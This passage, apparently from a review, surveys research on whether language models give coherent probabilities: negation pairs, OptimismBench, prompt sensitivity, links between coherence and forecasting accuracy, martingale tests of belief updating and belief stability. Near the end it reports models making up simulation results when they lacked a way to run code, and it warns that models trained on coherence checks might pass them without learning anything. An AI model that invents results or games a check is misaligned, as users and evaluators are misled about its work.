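The two Qwen rows come from the same model and the same questions, but their errors go in opposite directions, and one is more than twice as large as the other. With the first-token readout, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 41% of pairs. On average, it gave 11% to "the label is entailment" and 42% to "the label is not entailment". A researcher who used only this readout would conclude that Qwen accepts too few statements, whereas its written numbers suggest that it accepts too many.

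The ranking also depends on how one summarizes the errors. Qwen usually wrote round numbers, and 70% of its written probabilities were either 0.05 or 0.95, which add up to exactly 1. As a result, only 11.9% of Qwen's written pairs had sums more than 0.1 away from 1, compared with 19.0% of Jev's. Qwen's average error was still nearly twice as large as Jev's, because its sums were far from 1 when they did miss.

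These results do not show that Jev is more coherent than language models in general. Li and colleagues tested only one language model, with reasoning turned off. They cite another experiment in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation were almost perfectly consistent. GPT-OSS-120B also did far better on the stock questions. The sum of its probabilities for a range and the opposite of that range can have missed 1 by at most about 0.004 on average, since a bigger gap would have allowed a higher profit than Andrews and Sarkar found. But we cannot rank the systems using scores from such different sets of questions.

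### Three answers that should add up to one

Jev's errors were larger when more than two answers had to be consistent with each other. When it was asked about each of the three labels separately, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 texts. Qwen's first-token probabilities added up to only 0.71.

Li and colleagues traced these totals to particular forms of question. Since exactly one label applies, a coherent system's probabilities for "the label is X" must average one third across the three labels, whichever label is correct. Jev's averaged 0.380, which is 0.047 too high. This excess is added once in a negation pair but three times in a set of three labels, so the three-label total is 0.14 too high.

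Jev's average answer for "the label is either X or Y" was 0.043 below the two thirds it should have been. A pull toward 50%, like the one in Zhu and Griffiths's experiment, would produce both errors but cannot fully explain Jev's answers. It should also lower the answers to "the label is not X", and those were almost exactly right on average.

Jev can also choose among the three labels in a single question, and its probabilities then always add up to 1. However, they differ from the probabilities it gives in separate yes-or-no questions by an average of 0.09 per label. The same threshold, such as "flag the case above 70%", could therefore lead to different decisions depending on which form of question the user asks.

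### Success, failure and stronger evidence

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models to estimate the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure in 60 everyday situations, such as a student preparing for an exam. The average total of the two estimates ranged from 92.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 116.6% for Zhipu's GLM-4.7-flash, and was above 100% for 14 of the 16 models. When the description stated the probability, for example "the acceptance rate is 25%", the models repeated it and the totals were correct.

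Cho and Koshiyama call a total above 100% optimism and a total below 100% pessimism. But their score is

chance of success + chance of failure − 100,

which stays the same if one swaps success and failure. It therefore cannot reveal which outcome a model favors. In the paper's own opening example, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Most people would call that optimistic, but the score is −15, which counts as pessimism. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the more "optimistic" models, gave success an average of 57% and failure 56%. The score does measure incoherence, along with its direction.

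Cho and Koshiyama compared versions of the same model before and after chatbot training, and their results suggest that this training can improve or worsen coherence. The average total went from 116.1% to 99.9% for Qwen3-14B and from 96.9% to 112.2% for Llama-3.1-70B. Totals fell in all five Qwen comparisons and rose in all four Llama comparisons. However, an average near 100% can hide errors that cancel out, and the larger Llama models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time before chatbot training.

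The researchers tested five models on two other kinds of question. One kind tested the rule that "A and B" cannot be more likely than A. In English, three models made no errors, and the other two broke the rule at most 10% of the time. There were only ten sets of these questions, so the differences between models may be due to one or two answers.

The other test gave a model increasingly strong evidence in four steps. For instance, a student's chance of passing an exam should not fall as she completes more practice papers. The models' probabilities moved in the wrong direction in 27.8% to 33.3% of comparisons in English. For the three models tested in ten languages, the rate was between 26% and 47%.

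A failure on this test is weaker evidence of incoherence than a failure on the "A and B" rule, because probability theory doesn't require that more practice papers make a pass more likely. That is the tester's judgment, and it may be wrong in some cases. The failure rate also counts a drop of one point the same as a drop of thirty, and small random variations can reverse the answers when two steps differ only slightly. A model that ignored the evidence and answered at random would go the wrong way about half the time, leaving ties aside, so a rate of 30% suggests that the models handle graded evidence poorly, though it doesn't measure how much money a bettor could make from them.

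### How the prompt changes the result

Andrews and Sarkar kept the 14 stock questions the same and varied the text around them. They did this only with GPT-OSS-120B, so other models might react differently.

Useful information in the prompt did not always make the model more coherent. When the prompt included how many of the past 60 returns fell in each range, the model became more coherent. With instructions to count the returns itself, start from the resulting shares and then apply judgment, it became much less coherent. One possible reason is that the model counted or adjusted differently each time. Naming the company raised incoherence slightly, and adding a news headline about the company raised it a lot.

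Some prompts also included short personal notes. Coherence got significantly worse when the person asking mentioned that she had drunk coffee, that her phone battery was at 70%, that she was scared about the stock, or that she had invested 10% of her savings in it. The largest effects came from "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and from a note in which the person said she knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. In the worst cases, incoherence rose about tenfold.

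The gut-feeling note is a special case. The researchers attached it to every question, so in one session the person gave a 70% chance that the return would fall in a certain range, and in another she gave a 70% chance that it would not. A forecaster who gave her opinion a little weight each time would be reasonable within each session but incoherent across them. The details about the coffee and the phone battery give a forecaster no reason to change the estimate, so they can't justify incoherence in the same way.

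Incoherence fell when the prompt included both a question and its negation. It almost disappeared when the prompt included all 14 questions, and what remained was about what rounding would produce. The model can therefore give coherent answers when related questions are in the same prompt, but when asked only one, it does not consistently work out the answers to the others first.

Which of these results matters depends on how people use the model. A single analyst could put all her questions in one prompt, but separate users cannot. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) ask about related future events both in separate chats and in one chat, and treat coherence within one chat as the weaker requirement.

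### Noise, confidence and wording

Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice, a few minutes apart, to find out how much of its error was random variation. From the differences, they calculated that a coherent system with the same amount of variation would have an average error of 0.013. Jev's was 0.064, and averaging its two answers reduced it only to 0.063. In the 2023 forecasting tests, Fluri and colleagues repeated one wording four times and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong paraphrase violations. Andrews and Sarkar got only a modest improvement from averaging five runs of GPT-OSS-120B. They ran the other 14 models once, so they could not separate random variation from lasting disagreement in those models.

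Confidence can also distort a comparison. A system that answers almost everything with 1% or 99% has little room for small errors, so it may look coherent just because its probabilities are extreme. Li and colleagues checked this by keeping only the 253 pairs in which Jev and Qwen gave similar probabilities to the original statement. On those pairs, Jev's error was 0.028 and Qwen's first-token error was 0.257. The gap of 0.229 was the same as before.

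Jev's score nevertheless depended on how difficult the texts were. Its error averaged 0.142 when its answer to the original statement was between 30% and 70%, and 0.018 when that answer was at most 10% or at least 90%. Jev would have scored better on a test with more clear-cut cases. Qwen's first-token error was about 0.3 at every level of confidence.

The effect of wording is harder to rule out, because Li and colleagues used only one phrasing for each negated statement. However, they also tested an equivalent statement without "not". When one of three labels must apply, "the label is not X" means the same as "the label is either Y or Z". Jev's answers to these two versions differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as its negation error. Some of that error may therefore come from sensitivity to phrasing in general rather than a special difficulty with "not". Li and colleagues also cite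 an earlier audit in which rewording a question changed Jev's answers as much as negating it did.

Potash used repeated wordings, which make it possible to distinguish sensitivity to phrasing from persistent incoherence. The two most coherent models he tested were within about two percentage points of coherence on average.

Longer reasoning has not eliminated the problem. *Revealed Rationality* notes that Paleka and colleagues had already found substantial violations in models that reason at length before answering. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that newer forecasting systems, in which a language model works through several steps as an agent, still give conflicting answers to related questions.

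## Does a more coherent model forecast better?

In most experiments so far, more coherent models have also made more accurate forecasts. If that link were dependable, a researcher could use coherence to choose between forecasters, or to decide which answers to trust, before anyone knew the outcomes. However, a forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still badly wrong, so the link depends on how actual models behave.

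### A correlation among models of 2024

Paleka and colleagues tested whether more coherent models forecast better, using two sets of questions with known outcomes. The first was their 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold, which covered May to mid-August 2024. The second was 1,000 questions that language models wrote from news articles about July and August 2024. Perplexity, an AI search service, supplied the outcomes for the news questions, and its error rate was below 5% in the researchers' tests. All the events happened after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the outcomes.

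The researchers built 15 forecasters from 2024 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Some forecasters gave a probability immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers calculated each forecaster's Brier score and its average violation on each consistency check, then correlated the two across forecasters. A positive correlation means less coherent forecasters were also less accurate.

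| Relation | Arbitrage metric, forecasting sites | Arbitrage metric, news | Frequentist metric, forecasting sites | Frequentist metric, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
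| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| And–or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The two conditional relations predicted accuracy most reliably. One possible reason is that a forecaster can satisfy the negation check, but not these two, by answering close to 50% every time. On the news questions, forecasters that violated the negation check more were slightly more accurate. The choice of metric also changed the correlation, which for "expected evidence" on the questions from forecasting sites was 0.20 with one metric and 0.77 with the other.

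The researchers excluded forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to everything, because they thought including such weak forecasters would unfairly favor their claim. One of the excluded forecasters was the smallest Llama model when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

That left at most 14 forecasters, which is too few for a precise estimate. With 14, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.81 for a correlation of 0.49, and about 0.58 to 0.95 for a correlation of 0.85. Even these intervals are too narrow, because several of the forecasters used the same model. The 0.92 for the conditional relation is also the highest of 40 correlations in the table, so it is probably due in part to luck.

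For comparison, Paleka and colleagues correlated the Brier scores with error rates on the college questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The correlations were 0.55 for the questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions. Combined coherence correlated more strongly with the Brier scores on both sets, which suggests that it may reflect something about forecasting that isn't measured by a knowledge test. But with so few forecasters, the difference could be due to chance.

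A model's Brier score also depends on how recent its training data are. A strong model with older data may forecast worse than a weaker model with newer data, even if the strong model is very coherent. This would tend to hide a link between coherence and accuracy. On the other hand, Paleka and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment that found little or no correlation between answering reworded questions consistently and answering truthfully. That test used questions about common misconceptions, and a model that has learned a misconception can repeat it however the question is worded.

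### Seven current models and an unstated cause

In an October 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Potash tested newer models on invented problems. Because the problems had exact answers, he could measure coherence and accuracy on the same questions without waiting for events to happen.

In one problem, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful, with 85% of its reports correct, or careless, with 55% correct. The model sees the sources' track records but has to infer which kind each one is. The correct probability that one of them, a gazette, is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall chance is therefore

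0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

For each problem, Potash measured the gap, in log-odds, between the model's direct answer and the one its other answers imply. Some problems gave all the numbers, while others used words such as "usually". The hardest problems used the claims from HoVer.

The table gives each model's average gap in log-odds and percentage points, its persistent incoherence, and its average error against the correct answer. An asterisk marks persistent incoherence whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The last column gives the average length of the model's reasoning in tokens (words or parts of words).

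| Model | Average gap | Gap in points | Persistent incoherence | Average error | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08* | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27* | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28* | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
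| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35* | 0.50 | 1,100 |

The more coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.79 between the average gaps and the average errors. Gemini was an exception, as it was more coherent than Haiku but less accurate. Seven models are too few to show how common such exceptions are.

Gemini and GLM had the same average gap for different reasons. GLM's gaps mostly changed direction when Potash reworded the question, so averaging its answers over several wordings would remove much of the problem. Gemini's gaps varied just as much, but around values that were not close to zero. DeepSeek's answers were almost perfectly coherent on most problems and consistently incoherent on a few. Its persistent incoherence is higher than its average gap because that measure squares the gaps, giving large ones more weight.

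These estimates of persistent incoherence come from only 57 problems, so they are imprecise. The estimate for Opus is zero, but its confidence interval extends to 0.14, so Potash's results do not show that Opus is more coherent than GPT.

All seven models were nearly coherent on the simpler problems that gave every number. The gaps were largest on the HoVer claims with verbal descriptions, averaging 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

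Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. The two most coherent models wrote the least, but they differ from the others in many ways. Potash also could not give every model the same reasoning setting, so he compared the three wordings of each question within each model. The wording that prompted the longest reasoning did not reliably produce more or less coherent answers. The correlations between reasoning length and gap ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and every confidence interval included zero.

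### Using disagreement to find doubtful answers

Coherence may be more useful for finding a single model's doubtful answers than for ranking models. Potash found that larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer in all seven models, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. When Gemini's gap was at most 0.1, its average error was 0.41 in log-odds, enough to turn a correct 50% into 60%. When the gap was above 0.5, its average error was 1.68, enough to turn 50% into 84%. For the other models, answers with large gaps had two to five times the error of answers with small ones, although GPT had only two large gaps and Opus four.

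Part of this correlation is mechanical, as Potash points out. If two answers to the same question differ, at least one of them must be wrong, and

gap ≤ error of the direct answer + error of the implied answer.

A gap of 0.5 therefore means that one of the two answers is off by at least 0.25. If the two answers had independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size, the rank correlation between the gap and the direct answer's error would be about 0.37, close to the lowest of Potash's results. The gap can still be useful as a warning, but a correlation of this size can arise without any deeper connection between coherence and good judgment.

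Differences between the problems probably raised the correlation too. The direct answer's average error across all seven models was 0.09 on problems with stated numbers and 0.69 on problems with verbal descriptions. The verbal problems also tended to produce larger gaps, so combining the two types creates a correlation even if the gap and the error are unrelated within each type. Part of the "error" on the verbal problems also comes from the number a model assigns to a word like "usually", which has no single correct value.

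One of Potash's problems shows how a gap between a model's answers can expose a specific mistake, even to someone who doesn't know the right answer. A table listed 300 batteries from two production lines, some charged slowly and some fast. The question was how likely a randomly chosen battery would be to keep its capacity if it were charged slowly, whichever line it came from. DeepSeek answered 67.35%, which is the success rate among the batteries that had been charged slowly. Most of those came from the older line, whose slowly charged batteries did better than the newer line's. DeepSeek's answers about each line separately were correct and implied 60.5%, the right answer.

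However, a gap between the direct and implied answers doesn't show which one to keep. When the two disagreed sharply, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. Across all the problems, it was closer in 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. A user could reasonably treat a large gap as a reason to check an answer by hand, though this takes four or six extra questions each time. These results don't justify automatically replacing the direct answer with the implied one.

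### Coherent forecasters that are useless

A small gap between two answers does not guarantee that either is good, because both can make the same mistake. Filbry and colleagues test coherence so that failures reflect faulty logic rather than missing knowledge, and they call comparison with outcomes "an external and orthogonal criterion". Some simple imaginary forecasters show how much coherence and accuracy can differ.

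A forecaster that answers 50% to everything satisfies seven of the ten relations that Paleka and colleagues test. They acknowledge that a bad forecaster could pass a single check this way, but they expect passing many different checks to be hard without a consistent model of the world.

But a forecaster can be consistent without having any information about the world. For example, it could treat every basic question as a separate fair coin toss. It would then give rain 50%, strong wind 50%, both together 25%, at least one of them 75%, and wind given rain 50%. These forecasts satisfy all ten relations. Producing them requires working out how the questions are logically related, but it requires no information about the weather. The forecaster's Brier score on the basic questions would be 0.25, because it answers 50% to each one.

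A dogmatic forecaster can do even worse by inventing one complete story about the future and giving 100% to everything that happens in it and 0% to everything else. No bettor can make a guaranteed profit from these probabilities, because the story might come true. If the story is wrong on 40% of the questions, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.40.

Accurate probabilities must be nearly coherent. If each of a forecaster's probabilities is within five percentage points of the true one, the whole list is within five points of a coherent list, because the true probabilities are coherent. The guaranteed profit per unit staked is then at most 0.05. A guaranteed profit of 0.20 therefore proves that at least one probability is wrong by 20 points or more. A profit close to zero proves almost nothing about accuracy, since the forecaster's errors could be tiny or enormous.

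The coin-tosser and the dogmatist are unrealistic, and coherence could still be a good guide to the accuracy of models that nobody has trained to be coherent. It becomes less trustworthy once developers train on it, because a model might learn to pass the checks without learning anything about the future. Paleka and colleagues warn of this as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value when people make it a target. Removing incoherence also leaves most errors in place. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, moving a forecaster's answers to a nearby coherent set eliminated every violation the researchers measured but improved its Brier score by only 2.8%.

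### General ability as a common cause

More capable models may be both more coherent and more accurate without either property causing the other. Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of the correlation they report.

Other experiments show that coherence tends to improve with ability. Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared models from five families that had not been trained as chatbots. Larger models and models with better scores on standard tests changed their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem after new evidence. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that the most capable models are much less likely to give incompatible answers when a researcher changes the form of a question. For example, a model's answers are incompatible if it gives an event a 60% chance but refuses to bet on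 it at two-to-one odds.

Coherence can still predict accuracy if abler models are usually better at both. A buyer comparing a strong model with a weak one can then expect the more coherent one to forecast better, but she could learn much the same from an ordinary test of ability. A coherence test would be most useful for choosing between models of similar ability, and the correlations across all models are weak evidence about that case. The comparison with MMLU is the closest evidence, but it covers at most 14 forecasters.

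Potash compared answers from one model, so differences in ability between models could not affect the comparison. Differences in difficulty between questions still could, because a hard question can make a model both incoherent and wrong.

### The benchmark for 2028

Paleka and colleagues offer their 900 questions about events up to 2028 as a prototype for testing long-range forecasters before the outcomes are known. Using them this way assumes that a correlation found in 2024 models, on questions about events a few months away, also holds for later models and for questions about events several years away. Nobody can check that directly until the outcomes are known.

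Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used the benchmark this way in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 52,000 open-ended questions from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions, rewarding it for accurate forecasts with suitable confidence. On 302 new questions about May to August 2025, the trained model was more accurate and better calibrated than the original. The researchers then measured its coherence on the questions about 2028 to see whether its long-range forecasts had also improved, citing the correlation between coherence and accuracy as their reason for using this test.

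The paper's main text reports coherence improvements of 44% on the arbitrage metric and 19% on the frequentist metric, but the detailed results in its appendix show improvements of only 15% and 4%. The average arbitrage violation fell from 0.031 to 0.026.

The change also varied between relations. On the arbitrage metric, violations fell by 75% for "and" and by 67% for "consequence", but rose by 46% for negation. Without the negation check, the average would have fallen by about 25%. A researcher using only the negation check would have concluded that the training made the model worse, although its forecasts of known outcomes had improved. The negation check was also a poor guide to accuracy on the 2024 news questions, where it correlated negatively with the Brier score.

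## Do models' beliefs hold together as they learn and reason?

Nearly all the tests described so far compare answers a model gives at one moment, but logical induction is mostly about how probabilities change as a reasoner gets more time to think. A reasoner's probabilities can be coherent every day and still change over time in ways a bettor could exploit.

Language models' beliefs often change in predictable ways, both during reasoning and over long sequences of answers. But recent models that reason before answering can follow Bayes' theorem almost exactly when a problem supplies all the numbers. None of these experiments covers unproved mathematical statements, the original subject of logical induction.

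### What the theorems require over time

Garrabrant and colleagues prove several theorems about a list of statements φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that a fast program can write out. In each theorem, the difference between the prices on day *n* or later and what they should be shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

If every statement on the list is provable, the price of φₙ on day *n* approaches 1 as *n* grows. The rate of one statement per day is arbitrary. A fast program can also write out two statements a day, or *n*² statements by day *n*, and the inductor eventually learns the pattern at that rate too. If the final prices follow a pattern that a fast program can compute, the price of φₙ stays close to that pattern from day *n* onward.

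Similar results cover long computations. If every program on a list eventually stops, the price on day *n* of "program *n* stops" approaches 1 as *n* grows, even if the programs take far longer than *n* days to run. If none of the programs stops, the axioms may be too weak to prove it, but the price on day *n* of "program *n* stops within *f*(*n*) steps" still approaches 0 for any computable function *f*.

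A logical inductor also learns its own current prices. For example, the price it gives the statement "today's price of φₙ is between 60 and 70 cents" approaches 1 on days when the price of φₙ is inside that range and 0 on days when it is outside, except within a margin at the edges that shrinks over time.

In symbols, the rule that an inductor's current probability comes to match the one it expects to have later is

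Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)],

where f(*n*) is a later day and Eₙ is the inductor's expected value on day *n*.

Trusting one's later beliefs requires more than expecting them to average out to one's current belief. Suppose a reasoner gives a conjecture a 50% chance of being true and expects a week's work to move her to either 95% or 5%, with equal probability. The average is 50%, as it should be. But if she also thinks the conjecture is only 70% likely to be true in the cases where she reaches 95%, she doesn't trust her later judgment. A logical inductor learns not to distrust itself in this way.

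### The martingale property

Statisticians call the rule that today's probability equals the expected value of tomorrow's the martingale property. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 60% chance of becoming law, and a committee votes on it tomorrow. She thinks the committee has a 75% chance of approving it, which would raise her probability to 70%. Rejection would lower it to 30%. Her expected probability tomorrow is

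0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%,

so she has the property. If rejection would leave her at 50% instead, the average would be 65%, and she should say 65% today. Otherwise a trader could buy from her at 60 cents and sell back the next day for 65 cents on average.

This forecaster is three times as likely to raise her probability as to lower it, but her average change is zero because the possible fall is three times as large as the possible rise. Researchers often summarize the property by saying that the direction of an update should be unpredictable, which is therefore slightly too strong.

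The property applies when people change their beliefs by reasoning, as well as when they get new information. Someone who gives a 10% probability to "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" should expect a 10% chance that computing the digit will raise her probability to 100%, and a 90% chance that it will lower it to 0%.

Anyone who updates by Bayes' theorem has the martingale property, meaning that the average of her possible future credences, weighted by her own probabilities, equals her current credence. Violating this property is therefore evidence against a reasoner, but satisfying it shows little by itself, because someone who never changes her mind satisfies it too.

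### Reasoning that strengthens the first opinion

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether written reasoning moves a model's belief further in the direction it already leaned. They fitted a straight line to the changes in belief across many questions:

change in belief = β₁ × earlier belief + β₀ + error.

The Martingale Score is the slope β₁, which should be zero for a reasoner with the martingale property. A positive score means that high probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, the average change is four percentage points higher for beliefs that start at 90% than for those that start at 50%.

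The study tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and conference decisions to accept or reject papers. Each model reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. Some prompts encouraged the model to challenge its first view, and others told it to stick to that view. GPT-4o read the reasoning and scored the belief expressed at each step.

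With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 scores were positive. They averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. Each score measures a single step, so the effect can compound. If the pattern were symmetric around 50%, a score of 0.1 would move a belief of 70% to 72% after one step and to about 82% after five. Encouraging critical thinking made little difference. The average score was 0.072 with that encouragement and 0.075 with no special prompt.

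Debate gave a different result for forecasting. Twelve of the 18 scores were negative, and none of the 18 was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Good reasoning can also produce a positive score. The martingale property concerns the changes that the reasoner expects, while the regression uses the changes that occur. Suppose a cautious forecaster gives 70% to events that happen nine times in ten and 30% to events that happen one time in ten. Good evidence would tend to push her toward 90% and 10%, so her forecasts would improve and her score would be positive.

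The accuracy results count against that explanation for the forecasting questions. Set-ups with Martingale Scores further from zero had worse Brier scores, even after He and colleagues controlled for the model, prompt and reasoning method. On their fitted line for step-by-step forecasting, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a score of 0.04 to one worse than 0.25. They describe the link as causal, but a regression cannot establish that. They did not find the same link for paper decisions.

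Another problem is that GPT-4o could score only the belief that a model had expressed so far. A model that had already settled on an answer but built up its case gradually would seem to become more convinced. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human readers, but this agreement doesn't remove the problem, because the humans were reading the same text.

Random scoring errors, by contrast, cannot easily explain positive results, because they lower the score. A first reading that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one. If beliefs varied with a standard deviation of 25 points and each reading had an independent error of five points, a perfect Bayesian would score about −0.04. That is as large in magnitude as the average forecasting result, so the true entrenchment could be greater than measured. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in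 biochemical domains* (2026) applies the Martingale Score to agents choosing experiments and corrects for such errors by using the previous step's reading to separate the current belief from its noise.

The score can also miss violations. A model whose probabilities always rose by ten points would get a score of zero, because the change wouldn't depend on the starting probability. The intercept β₀ would show the drift, but it isn't part of the score.

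### Learning from invented data

A model should not learn anything from data it makes up itself. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used this principle in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* to test in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without further training.

The motivating example is a drug trial with 100 patients, half of whom have finished. The company asks a language model to fill in the other 50 results and uses them to decide whether to continue. If the order of the patients carries no information, the model's prediction for patient 51 should equal its average prediction for patient 100 across all the results it might generate for the patients in between.

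A simple Bayesian calculation has this property. Suppose a coin has landed heads 15 times in 50 flips and all biases were equally likely beforehand. The probability of heads on the next flip is 16/52, or 30.8%. An imagined head would raise it to 32.1%, and an imagined tail would lower it to 30.2%. The average of these two values, weighted by the chances of heads and tails, is exactly the original 16/52.

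Falck and colleagues gave models 50 coin flips, had them continue the sequence many times, and compared the results with those of the Bayesian calculation. When the models generated 25 more flips, most stayed within the range expected from chance, though GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coin biases. Over 100 generated flips, more models fell outside the range. In the main test using numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed the test using short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

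Even a small chance of going off course at each invented flip adds up over a long sequence. At 1% per flip, a model would go off course at least once in about 22% of 25-flip sequences and 63% of 100-flip sequences. The researchers concentrated on short sequences and removed outliers so that rare lapses would not determine the result. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the exact failure rates are weak evidence about current models.

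Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, moved the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same question repeatedly in one sequence, with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it, because the probabilities within individual sequences could still move predictably.

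The settled opinion could also be worse than the original. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the most frequent answer in the long sequences was right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the model answered once. Putting five of the model's ordinary answers in the prompt reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78%. Kim and colleagues also found that less drift did not consistently improve calibration.

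### Learning from real evidence

Models do better when they get real evidence along with the probabilities needed to interpret it. Filbry and colleagues created fictional worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. They gave each model the starting probabilities, the exact rules linking classes to results, and the results so far. They then compared its answers with those from Bayes' theorem.

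Without reasoning, all five open models tested updated badly. By the end, they gave the correct class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. With reasoning turned on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact probabilities, and Google's Gemma 4 31B matched the program throughout. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

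The researchers also used the game Twenty Questions, in which a player identifies an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. Here they asked the model how probable each answer would be for each animal, and used its responses as the likelihoods. A model with strange ideas about animals could therefore pass if it combined them consistently. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B was mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

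Other 2026 experiments on messier problems found larger departures from Bayesian updating. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models playing strategic games updated their beliefs in a roughly Bayesian way in early rounds, then got worse at it as the games went on. In those early rounds, the beliefs researchers read from the models' internals followed Bayes' theorem better than the beliefs the models stated. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), large models' beliefs about whether to convict a defendant correlated moderately with the Bayesian answers, but still deviated from them when the prompt told the models to follow Bayes' theorem.

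In both the strategic games and the invented coin flips, the models became less reliable over longer sequences, whereas the theorems show that a logical inductor's errors eventually shrink with time. A long conversation differs from a long period of learning, however, because a model's training stays fixed while its prompt grows.

### A measure of belief stability

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, asked how well a belief holds up given everything else the model considers plausible. A model might accept "Oslo is in Norway" without ruling out "Oslo is in Sweden", which would make the first belief fragile.

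They used a probe, a small program trained to read a model's internal activity, to estimate how strongly the model treats a statement as true, false or neither. A statement counts as a belief if "true" gets the highest probability. The belief threshold *t* is the lowest probability of "true" among those beliefs. The stability of a belief P is then

the share of other statements x that the model does not reject for which Pr(P given x) > *t*.

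To estimate Pr(P given x), the researchers ran the probe on the sentence "Given x, P". If a model doesn't reject 200 other statements and P stays above the threshold for 176 of them, its stability is 0.88. The typical average across 12 models was also 0.88 for statements about where cities are, compared with 0.71 for medical uses of drugs and 0.74 for word definitions.

The probabilities for P, x and "Given x, P" were exactly coherent in at most 0.21% of pairs for any model and subject. Most of the misses were small, though. Moving each probability by 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points, depending on the subject, would typically have made the three coherent.

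The rules allow only a narrow range of probabilities when a model is confident. Suppose the probe gives P a 98% chance of being true, 1% of being false and 1% of being neither, and gives x a 1% chance of being false. "Given x, P" must then have a 97% to 98% chance of being true, so a reading of 96% fails. The rules also come from a three-valued logic in which "Given x, P" can never be more likely to be true than P alone, whereas in ordinary probability evidence can make a statement more likely.

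The measure concerns new information, but its readings all describe a model at one moment. Dies and colleagues separately had a simulated user challenge each model's answer three times. Among beliefs of equal strength, the less stable ones moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, though the difference was clearly above zero in only 11. The researchers also caution that stability isn't always good, since a false belief that survives every objection would score highly.

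### Unproved statements and long computations

None of these experiments involved asking a model for the probability of an unproved conjecture or the output of a computation too long to run, though other researchers may have done this.

A harder version of the protein test comes closest. The rules and results still determined the right probabilities, but no formula could produce them, so a model needed to run a simulation. Its uncertainty about those probabilities was therefore logical. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, but without a way to run code, models made up simulation results or relied on crude approximations. When Filbry and colleagues let Gemini use Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right answers.

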